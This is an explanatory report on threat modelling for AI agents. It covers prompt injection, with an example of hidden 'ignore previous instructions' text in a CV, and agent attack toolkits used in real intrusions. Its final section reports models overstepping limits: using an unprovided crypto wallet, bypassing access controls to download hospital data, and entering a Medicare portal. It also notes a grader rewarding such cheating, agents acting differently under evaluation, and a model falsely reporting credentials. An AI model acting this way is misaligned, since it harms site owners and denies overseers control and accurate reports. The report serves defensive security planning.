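# Threat modelling for AI agents and agent economies: what security capability organisations need and how long it takes to build

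## What is threat modelling, and what do AI agents change about it?

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and deciding what to do about it, preferably while the system is still easy to change. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, who or what could harm it and how, and what the organisation will do in response. The practice developed around conventional software, which follows fixed rules and does much the same thing every time it runs.

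An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. It might read a company's email, look up a supplier in a database and pay an invoice. Organisations now run agents themselves and also face intruders who run them.

### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions, whose wording the security engineer Adam Shostack and others refined between 2006 and 2014. An example from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) shows how the questions work. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the paper with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In the example, a company has an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. For convenience, it also gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and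 contract files.

The first question is "What are we working on?" A course text from the University of Wisconsin–Madison breaks this down into identifying the users, components, resources and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line that information or requests cross when they move between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust, such as the point where a vendor's email enters the company. The team also lists its assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. Money and contracts are obvious ones. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds some that teams tend to neglect, including the integrity of the agent's actions and users' trust in its output. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" invites a team to re-examine everything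 it has ever built, and changes to finished software are expensive.

The team then asks "What can go wrong?" and looks for attack paths, the sequences of steps that lead from something an attacker can reach to something the organisation values. In the Australian scenario, the attacker compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and through it uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off because the logs show only a trusted agent's normal activity.

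Many teams use a checklist called STRIDE so that they don't rely on imagination alone. It covers six types of threat, whose initials form its name. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples apply them to the purchasing agent.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
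| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An intruder with a stolen key poses as the purchasing agent |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An intruder alters the bank details in a contract |
| Repudiation | Not owning up to an action | A manager denies approving a payment, and the log names only the agent |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | One vendor obtains a rival's prices |
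| Denial of service | Overwhelming a system so that it stops working | A flood of requests uses up the agent's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A vendor with no access to the payment system gets the agent to use it for them |

The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers for each threat. The company can mitigate it (a person approves every payment above a limit), eliminate it (the agent loses the payment tool), transfer it (an insurer covers the loss) or accept it. Shostack also counts a decision not to build something as a good result. His example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company must then guard even though nobody uses them again.

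The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which Shostack takes to cover both effectiveness and efficiency. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "good enough" instead. That wording suits beginners, but Shostack thinks it draws attention away from the longer view. A team can partly answer the question for conventional software by re-running its tests, but this is weaker evidence for an agent because of how agents work.

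### What an agent consists of

For security purposes an agent has five parts: a model, instructions, tools, memory and credentials.

The language model interprets the situation and selects the agent's next action. Two runs from the same prompt can end in different actions because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding information changes. Models also make up facts when their knowledge runs out, and an agent can then make a payment based on a false one.

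An agent's instructions set its goal and limits, mostly in ordinary language, so loose wording is a security problem. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

Tools turn a model's text output into actions. Each tool, such as email, a database or a payment service, adds actions that an attacker might get the agent to take. Tools also return text to the model. Even a tool's description can influence the model, which selects tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

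Memory is what an agent keeps from one step or session to the next, and it can make a brief compromise last. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps to handle security incidents. If someone plants a false note in its memory that a certain machine is already isolated from the network, the agent may keep suppressing valid alarms about that machine, even though nobody has tampered with the model or the tools.

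Credentials are the keys and tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. Together with the permissions attached to them, they limit the damage the agent can do. This is why the agencies strongly emphasise least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. An organisation has much more control over what a model can reach than over how often it goes wrong.

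### Prompt injection

The best-known weakness of agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate's CV includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has used a CV to instruct a system they had no access to.

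Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a vulnerable website passes them to its database, which runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to prioritise its real instructions, which makes attacks harder but doesn't create a firm boundary between data and instructions. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

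He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf, when they lack that authority themselves. If designers assume that this will sometimes happen, they need to examine what the deputy can do. The worst outcome for the recruiter is a wasted interview, whereas the purchasing agent could be tricked into making any payment the payment system permits.

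### Four kinds of threat

Prompt injection is only one of the ways an agent can cause harm, and it helps to sort them by who the adversary is, if there is one.

An attacking agent is one that an intruder directs against an organisation from outside. The adversary is the person or group using the agent. Even an organisation that uses no AI can face this threat. The US cyber security agency CISA uses the term "agentic offensive frameworks" for toolkits in which agents automate stages of an intrusion.

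A hijacked agent is an organisation's own agent that an outsider has turned against it, usually through text the agent reads. In that case the adversary is whoever wrote the text, and that person may never connect to the organisation's network because the agent already has an account there.

An uninstructed action is a harmful or forbidden action that neither the agent's operator nor an attacker told it to take. An example is the agent that turns off updates to improve uptime. Such actions are awkward for threat modelling, which has traditionally started by asking who the adversary is and what they want, because there is no adversary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls an AI agent an "SI agent", for super intelligence. It counts an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection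 or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. After a hijacking, investigators need to find the hostile text and close the route by which it arrived, whereas an uninstructed action involves no hostile text, so they have to look at the goal, the permissions and the model itself. The two can look identical at first, because in both cases a legitimate agent with valid credentials has done something it should not have.

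Finally, some harms arise between agents. The adversary may be another agent's owner or an outsider who has compromised one of the agents. If one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the second can affect the first. These harms can also occur without an adversary. Abuadbba and colleagues describe an agent that misreads a pattern in a log, and other agents that repeat its summary to one another until the mistake looks like a consensus.

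### Agent economies

Harms between agents become harder to manage when the agents have different owners. In an agent economy, many agents with different owners exchange messages, services and money. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to buy 500 office chairs. It contacts the agents of several furniture sellers, negotiates a price and delivery terms with one of them, and sends the payment, without anyone on either side reading the conversation.

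The seller's agent tries to get a good price for the seller, which is ordinary commerce, and no threat model should treat it as an attack. But the buyer's agent has to read the seller's agent's messages to negotiate, and each message crosses a trust boundary and might contain a fact, a bluff or an injected instruction.

"What are we working on?" also becomes harder to answer. Shostack advises each team to model the part it is working on and, ideally, to collaborate with the other teams to find threats to the whole. That is reasonable inside one company. In the chair purchase, however, the other team works for another firm with opposing interests and good commercial reasons to keep its agent's instructions private, so neither firm can draw the complete diagram.

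### Which older assumptions weaken

The four questions still apply to AI agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. However, threat modellers do need to revise some assumptions that they could usually leave unstated.

One assumption is that a component behaves the same way each time. Because this assumption fails for AI agents, Microsoft concludes that teams should stop ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood and prioritise them by impact alone. Behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. A smaller operator would see it far less often, since a purchasing agent that makes fifty decisions a day would take about 55 years to reach a million. However, that calculation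 treats failures as accidents. An attacker can keep rewording a message to search for the rare failure, so its average frequency is a poor guide to the risk of attack. Testing is also of limited help, because some agents behave differently during evaluations.

Threat modelling also assumed that data was separate from instructions, and the idea of a fixed trust boundary depended on that assumption. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, an account of a framework made for agents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes boundaries that depend on what the model does while it runs. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) applies STRIDE to an office assistant one component at a time, and the email intake, document search, model and tool connections all pass. Yet a hostile email can influence what the assistant retrieves,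 which changes its plan and leads it to send private data out through a tool it has permission to use, even though every component works as designed. Schneider finds that STRIDE does expose the problem when the reviewer applies it to the whole path.

Looking at whole paths means reviewing a larger system, and Shostack warns that the larger the system, the smaller the share of findings the team can act on. For agents, a sensible compromise is probably to trace only the paths that begin with text from outsiders and end at a tool that can do serious harm. In the purchasing case, that means following vendor messages to payments and contracts.

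Older threat models also assumed that an insider is a person. A hijacked agent has an insider's access and can appear to be working normally while it copies data or disables defences. An agent may also carry out a bad request that a human administrator might have questioned. In another of the Australian centre's scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

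The remaining assumption is that attackers work at human speed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that agentic attack toolkits increase the speed and scale of intrusions but leave attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (how they work, from broad aim to exact method) unchanged. A company's existing list of what attackers do should therefore still be usable, but its estimates of how long they take may be too long. Any defence that depends on an analyst reading an alert the next morning relies on those estimates.

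## Are attacks by AI agents still a secondary threat?

People who call attacks by AI agents a secondary threat may mean that the attacks are rare, that they are not a new kind of attack, or that an organisation has more urgent problems. By early December 2026 the attacks were no longer rare, though they still relied mostly on familiar methods. It is harder to decide how much priority they deserve, because largely the same measures stop AI agents and human intruders.

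### The 2025 cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the best-documented early cases. In August 2025 it disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand.

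In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes falsely reported obtaining working credentials, so the operators had to check its results.

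Most of the misuse Anthropic caught was less ambitious. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* summarises Anthropic's data on 832 accounts it banned. About two thirds of them used AI to write malware. Only 6.5%, or roughly 54 accounts, used it to help move through a network they had already entered.

These figures cover only what Anthropic noticed on its own service. But running the service let the company intervene, since it could read the attackers' requests and close their accounts. The tools that spread in 2026 removed much of that advantage.

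### ARTEX and Cairn

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands, run them and act on the results. ARTEX runs on whichever AI model the user picks, so an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another.

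The FBI notice *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) lists Claude and OpenAI's GPT models among those that ARTEX can use. But Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the copies that attackers controlled. Those models are capable and fairly cheap, and they showed no observable guardrails when the user described the job as a penetration test. The attackers in this wave therefore mostly did not use the strongest models available.

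According to the FBI, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and people were using it maliciously by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported that the developer withdrew the code on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then, other people had copies and a commercial version existed.

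Withdrawing the original did little to reduce the supply. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

Cairn is another toolkit of the same type. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, summarises large technology companies' reports on Cairn and ARTEX. Google saw Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies and found it effective at getting from a target's internet address to the attacker's final objective. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to breach several universities in Asia. Microsoft has seen evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed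 groups now use ARTEX. Extortion gangs also use such toolkits, according to Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*.

### How official assessments changed

Official assessments shifted within a few weeks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of Britain's NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of newly discovered flaws.

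Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This conflicts with the earlier statements less than it seems to, because they were partly about the large number of newly discovered flaws, whereas the rise involved old weaknesses.

CISA issued its alert on 30 November, after responding to "numerous incidents" involving agent toolkits at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the bureau's warning beyond ARTEX, which it called one example of a broader shift, and added law enforcement to the list of targets.

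The most useful figure on speed comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which less than three hours passed between the choice of a target and privileged (administrator-level) access to its cloud systems, which can be enough to create accounts, switch off defences or copy whole databases. The FBI gives the same figure for some ARTEX intrusions and credits it to an outside source, so the two agencies may be describing the same cases. The figure is not an average, and a typical intrusion may well take longer.

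### Which breaches involved agents?

Many organisations disclosed breaches that autumn. The evidence that AI agents were responsible varies widely from case to case, so the breaches can't all be attributed to them.

| Incident | Evidence that attackers used agent tools |
|---|---|
| Numerous incidents at US civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations | CISA responded to them and identifies agent toolkits, without numbers or names |
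| Theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions | The FBI attributes it to ARTEX |
| Compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | The FBI attributes it to ARTEX, but its extent is unclear |
| Breaches at several universities in Asia | Amazon attributes them to Cairn |
| Intrusions at US aerospace companies | Google saw Cairn in use |
| Breaches at the US Departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the federal courts and the FBI | Greig lists them as events of the same weeks and does not tie them to agent tools |

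The FBI wrote on 13 November that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (separate customer environments that depended on the service). The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from 19 November, has "attempted sign-ins" instead, which could include failed attempts. Neither version gives the number that succeeded.

Some of the breaches in the last row may be among the incidents CISA responded to. A CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the toolkits had affected. But CISA's statement about federal bodies can't account for the whole row, because "civilian executive branch" excludes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the courts.

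The November technology outages are even weaker evidence. They disrupted Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The Agriculture Department did report a security incident.

An investigator with full access to the logs can still struggle to tell whether an attacker used an agent. The FBI's list of signs includes very fast decisions, failed requests that are modified and retried almost at once, and the use of newly discovered credentials. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic. Investigators might mistake an agent for a person if the attacker removes the name and slows the agent down, and they might also mistake an ordinary script for an agent. The confirmed cases probably understate the true number, since agencies publish few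 details and careful attackers have reason to hide the tool.

### What the strongest models can do

The incidents mostly show what attackers achieved with cheap models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested stronger models on cyber ranges it builds, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
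| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

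The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, so even when it failed, it usually got well inside the network.

A month later, a newer version of the model doubled the earlier number of successes, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also solved Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before.

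AISI and the NCSC designed Zero Energy to be harder than the earlier ranges. It represents the office network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research, and it follows many recommended defensive practices. AISI had planted a route for the attacker in the earlier ranges, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI planted none in this one. The two models, both made by OpenAI, found routes without human help.

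KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the fullest account of the costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a successful run was $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest of twelve runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) uses that time in its headline, but the other runs took longer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, about 60 runs would cost $10,000, which few criminals would find prohibitive.

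These results have several limits:

- Nobody was defending the network. The tests therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access once a security team responded.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.
- The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users.
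- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public who asked the same models for the same thing should get a different result.
- All 23 successes were on one network. Twelve out of twelve implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy itself. It gives no comparable figure for any other network.

The NCSC, as quoted by KBY Technologies, warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's baseline security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

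Attackers may soon have this capability. AISI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, about as long as that lag, and models solved it the first time it was used in testing.

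### The case for calling the threat secondary

The agencies that warned about attacks by AI agents also gave the best arguments against alarm. CISA, which has handled such intrusions itself, says that agent toolkits change neither attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures nor the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC takes the same view in the passages quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that none of the weaknesses are new and that the agents run tools that give a typical attacker no new capability.

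The FBI's list of how ARTEX users got into systems supports this. It includes weak administrator passwords, web services with no authentication, stolen remote-access credentials and SQL injection. Nearly all the methods on the list were already familiar to security teams ten years ago.

If the weaknesses are old, existing defences should work, and there is some evidence that they do. The NCSC believes that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. In the activity the FBI describes, security software on individual machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that manage accounts across a network. The toolkits also send large volumes of traffic, which can set off alarms. An organisation with limited money can reasonably decide to fix the basics, which also protect it from human attackers, rather than start a separate programme against AI attacks.

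The attackers' aims haven't changed much either. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. ThreatRoundup points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the work. A threat model that already lists criminals seeking money and states seeking secrets has the right adversaries.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues from the history of automated hacking tools that any advantage AI gives attackers would be temporary. In its account, earlier tools did not make hacking effortless for everyone. Attackers adopted them, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems, and human skill still mattered once the tools were standard.

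Past alarms also give some reason for doubt. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

Another example is the emergency over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By late October there were no reports of mass exploitation.

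Many of the people who comment on this threat also sell defences against it. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Darren Guccione, who runs the access-management company Keeper Security, criticises his industry for chasing "silver bullets" and pitching AI tools as the only answer to AI attacks. He recommends tighter control of accounts and access, which is what his own company sells. The advice may still be good, but buyers should discount vendors' estimates of urgency, even those that sound modest.

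### How the case holds up

CISA's claim is probably right, with one possible exception. But familiar methods can do more harm when attackers use them faster and against more organisations. CISA itself says the toolkits increase the number of targets and the variety of attack paths.

Suppose a company's security analysts work from nine to five. An intruder who starts at six in the evening and needs three hours has administrator privileges by nine, twelve hours before anyone reads the alert. If a human team used the same methods and triggered the same alarm but took three days, the intrusion would overlap with at least one working shift in most weeks, and analysts could read the alert before it was complete.

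Faster alarms would not fully solve this. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Zorz's article that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to shut down a production system can still take an hour. The toolkits' noise is therefore a weakness only where a person or an automatic control can act on it quickly. The NCSC also warns that future toolkits may be quieter.

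#### More organisations get close attention

Roth's more important argument is that an agent can study an ordinary company's custom applications, forgotten web addresses and old code. Skilled attackers used to be too few to do this, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced crude automated scans that tried the same things everywhere. A small firm with an unusual system used to get some protection from being obscure, but it can no longer count on that.

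The FBI's observations fit this argument. The bureau found that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting peripheral systems, such as supplier portals and legacy services, that get less attention than a company's main products. It also says that people with minimal technical expertise can now carry out complex intrusions against several targets at once. There is less public evidence for the second claim, because the FBI does not describe any particular novice or compare novices with experienced users. Several known ARTEX users are state-backed groups that were already skilled, but a shortage of skilled people limits them too, and agents let them run more operations with the same staff.

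Agents also change which weaknesses matter. In its December notice, the FBI says that AI-enabled attacks rapidly combine several low-level misconfigurations to gain administrative control. Security teams usually fix the most severe flaws first, so minor ones are fixed late or never. That was sensible when an expert needed several days to find a useful combination. The FBI now recommends fixing any flaw on a path to critical systems, even if it looks minor by itself. The weaknesses are familiar, as the NCSC says, but they include some that organisations knew about and decided to tolerate.

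#### Good practice is old, and many organisations still lack it

The statement that good practice would prevent nearly all these attacks is reassuring only for organisations that follow it. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) looks at the advice on AI that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave in June. Security professionals had been recommending all of it for years or decades, and much of it came up at a 1998 US congressional hearing on weak government computer security.

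After 28 years of advice, some organisations still lack basic defences, and a few more months probably won't change that. Many got away with it because nobody competent had looked at their systems. AI agents can turn these old weaknesses into a new problem, so the success of standard defences doesn't make the threat secondary for an organisation that lacks them.

RUSI's comparison with earlier tools is more persuasive about the long run than about 2027. RUSI accepts in the same commentary that AI tools may expose some organisations before they can respond. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in Martin's September report that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender whose agent crashes a server has caused an outage, whereas an attacker loses little from the same mistake.

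#### New flaws

One report may contradict CISA's claim that the targeted vulnerabilities are unchanged. According to Greig, Amazon said the hackers who breached the Asian universities had allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Installing patches promptly does not protect against a zero-day, but network segmentation and least privilege can still limit the damage.

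A single alleged case does not show that agents routinely find new flaws during intrusions, but the AISI results make this more plausible. Both Astra models did original security research in Zero Energy, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. CISA's description covers the incidents it had observed up to November 2026, and it may stop being accurate once attackers can run models this capable.

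The PHP episode gives less reason for calm than it first appears to. The fixes came out before any reported mass exploitation, and the flaws got extraordinary attention, with major websites restricting access while they patched. That suggests defenders can keep up when the whole industry is working on the same two flaws. ARTEX users have been attacking targets that get no such effort, such as a forgotten supplier portal at one company. Late October was also too early to declare the danger over.

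#### Whether the alarm is commercial

CISA, the NCSC and the Canadian centre have no products to sell, so commercial interest can't explain all of the alarm, but they do draw on companies that have. CISA's alert directs readers to reports by Google and Microsoft, and the FBI's November notice cites outside sources for many of its details, so these accounts are not fully independent of one another. The strongest evidence is what the agencies saw when they responded to incidents themselves, but they have published little detail about it, which makes their general claims hard to check.

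### Which meanings of "secondary" survive?

Attacks by AI agents are no longer secondary in the sense of being rare. Several governments have confirmed agent-driven intrusions, and CISA has handled many in a single country. Nobody has published the share of all intrusions that involve agents.

Greig reports that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over a month than in the previous year. If agents caused all of the additional breaches and none of the others, they would account for between 23% and 50% of the total. This estimate is rough because some of the increase may have other causes, which would lower the share, and some established attackers have surely switched to agents, which would raise it. Agent attacks could still be a minority of intrusions, but they are probably not rare.

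Attacks by AI agents are still mostly a secondary threat, if "secondary" means not new in kind. Attackers have the same goals and exploit the same sorts of weakness as before, with the possible exception of what Amazon reported. This may not remain true through 2027 if open models develop as the NCSC expects.

The claim that agent attacks deserve lower priority is partly right. An organisation that still has unpatched internet-facing systems, or administrators who log in with only a password, should fix those before it sets aside a separate budget for defences designed specifically for AI attackers. But this is no reason to put off the basics. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, summarises the agency's position as the same protections with more urgency. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than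 days, as KBY Technologies reports, and many will need different staffing or more automation to do so.

Agent attacks may be a leading concern for an organisation that already has basic security measures, because its remaining weakness is likely to be the time it takes to respond. They may also be a leading concern for an organisation whose safety depended on attackers not bothering to target it.

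The NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The risks to revisit first are those an organisation chose to accept. A company may have left a minor flaw in an old supplier portal because no skilled intruder would spend a week exploiting it, but an agent might now do so in an afternoon.

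## How does an organisation model the threats from its own agents?

An organisation that runs agents has to consider how they could harm it or others. An outsider might hijack an agent, or the agent might take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Suppose a manufacturer has a purchasing agent that reads email from suppliers and can place orders of up to €5,000 each without approval. The manufacturer's security team wants to know how much harm the agent could do and which controls are worth paying for.

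### List the agents and what they can do

The team first lists every agent, including any that a department set up for itself and any that came with software the company already had. Each agent gets a named owner and a record of what it can read, change and spend. The purchasing agent's record might look like this:

| | What the company intended | What the agent's account also allows |
|---|---|---|
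| Read | Supplier emails, stock levels, price lists | Everything else in the shared purchasing inbox |
| Change | Orders and delivery dates | Supplier records, including bank details |
| Spend | Up to €5,000 per order | Any number of orders |

The last column usually matters most. The team has to fill it in from the account's actual permissions, because a description of the agent's job will leave out what belongs there.

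The list should also cover the software that makes up each agent. In March 2026 a backdoored version of LiteLLM, which connects many agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in that period, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A company that didn't know which of its agents used LiteLLM would have struggled to find out whether it was affected.

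Agents can also use things that nobody gave them. In June 2026 an OpenAI model needed to make a payment to finish a test task, and it used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the model had found the wallet's publicly available details and reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". A record of only the credentials the testers had issued would have missed this wallet. The manufacturer should therefore search the documents and mailboxes its agent can read for forgotten passwords and keys.

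### Draw the boundaries and trace the paths

The purchasing agent has at least three trust boundaries. Supplier emails cross one when they enter the company, and the agent's orders cross another when they reach the purchasing system. The third, which is easier to overlook, lies between what the agent reads and what it stores in memory for later use.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the team should follow a message across all of them. An attacker could send an employee one email with hidden instructions, and when Copilot read it, Copilot could send internal data out of the company. The employee didn't have to click on anything, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode. Researchers demonstrated that this kind of hijacking can work, but the example is not a record of an actual theft.

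A similar path for the purchasing agent could have four steps:

1. An attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox sends an ordinary message with an instruction hidden in it.
2. The agent follows the instruction and changes the supplier's bank details.
3. A week later, the agent reorders a routine part from that supplier at the usual price.
4. The company pays the attacker.

A reviewer who looked only at the order would see a known supplier and a normal price. The company is much more likely to stop the attack at the second step, for example by having someone phone the supplier on a number already on file before anyone changes the bank details.

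MITRE, a US non-profit that does security research for the government, studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and set out the sequence of steps in each attack. It then identified "chokepoint techniques", the steps that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The manufacturer can look for its own chokepoints on a whiteboard. If four of its six attack paths pass through the supplier records, protecting those records is worth more than blocking any particular kind of email.

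### Include paths that have no attacker

Some harm begins when an agent meets an obstacle during a legitimate task. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 published six reports of misbehaviour by its own models alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini reports that there were 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later.

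In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model tried to get hospital data from an unnamed government website, which blocked its request. The model then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another AI model, used to grade the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that such grading contributed to a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because cheating that goes undetected in grading is rewarded and becomes more likely. A company that buys a model has no practical way to check whether cheating was rewarded during the model's training.

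In a similar breach, an OpenAI model researching Australian public healthcare costs entered restricted parts of the government's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The government says the model accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI notified the agency Services Australia on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*), 84 days after the intrusion.

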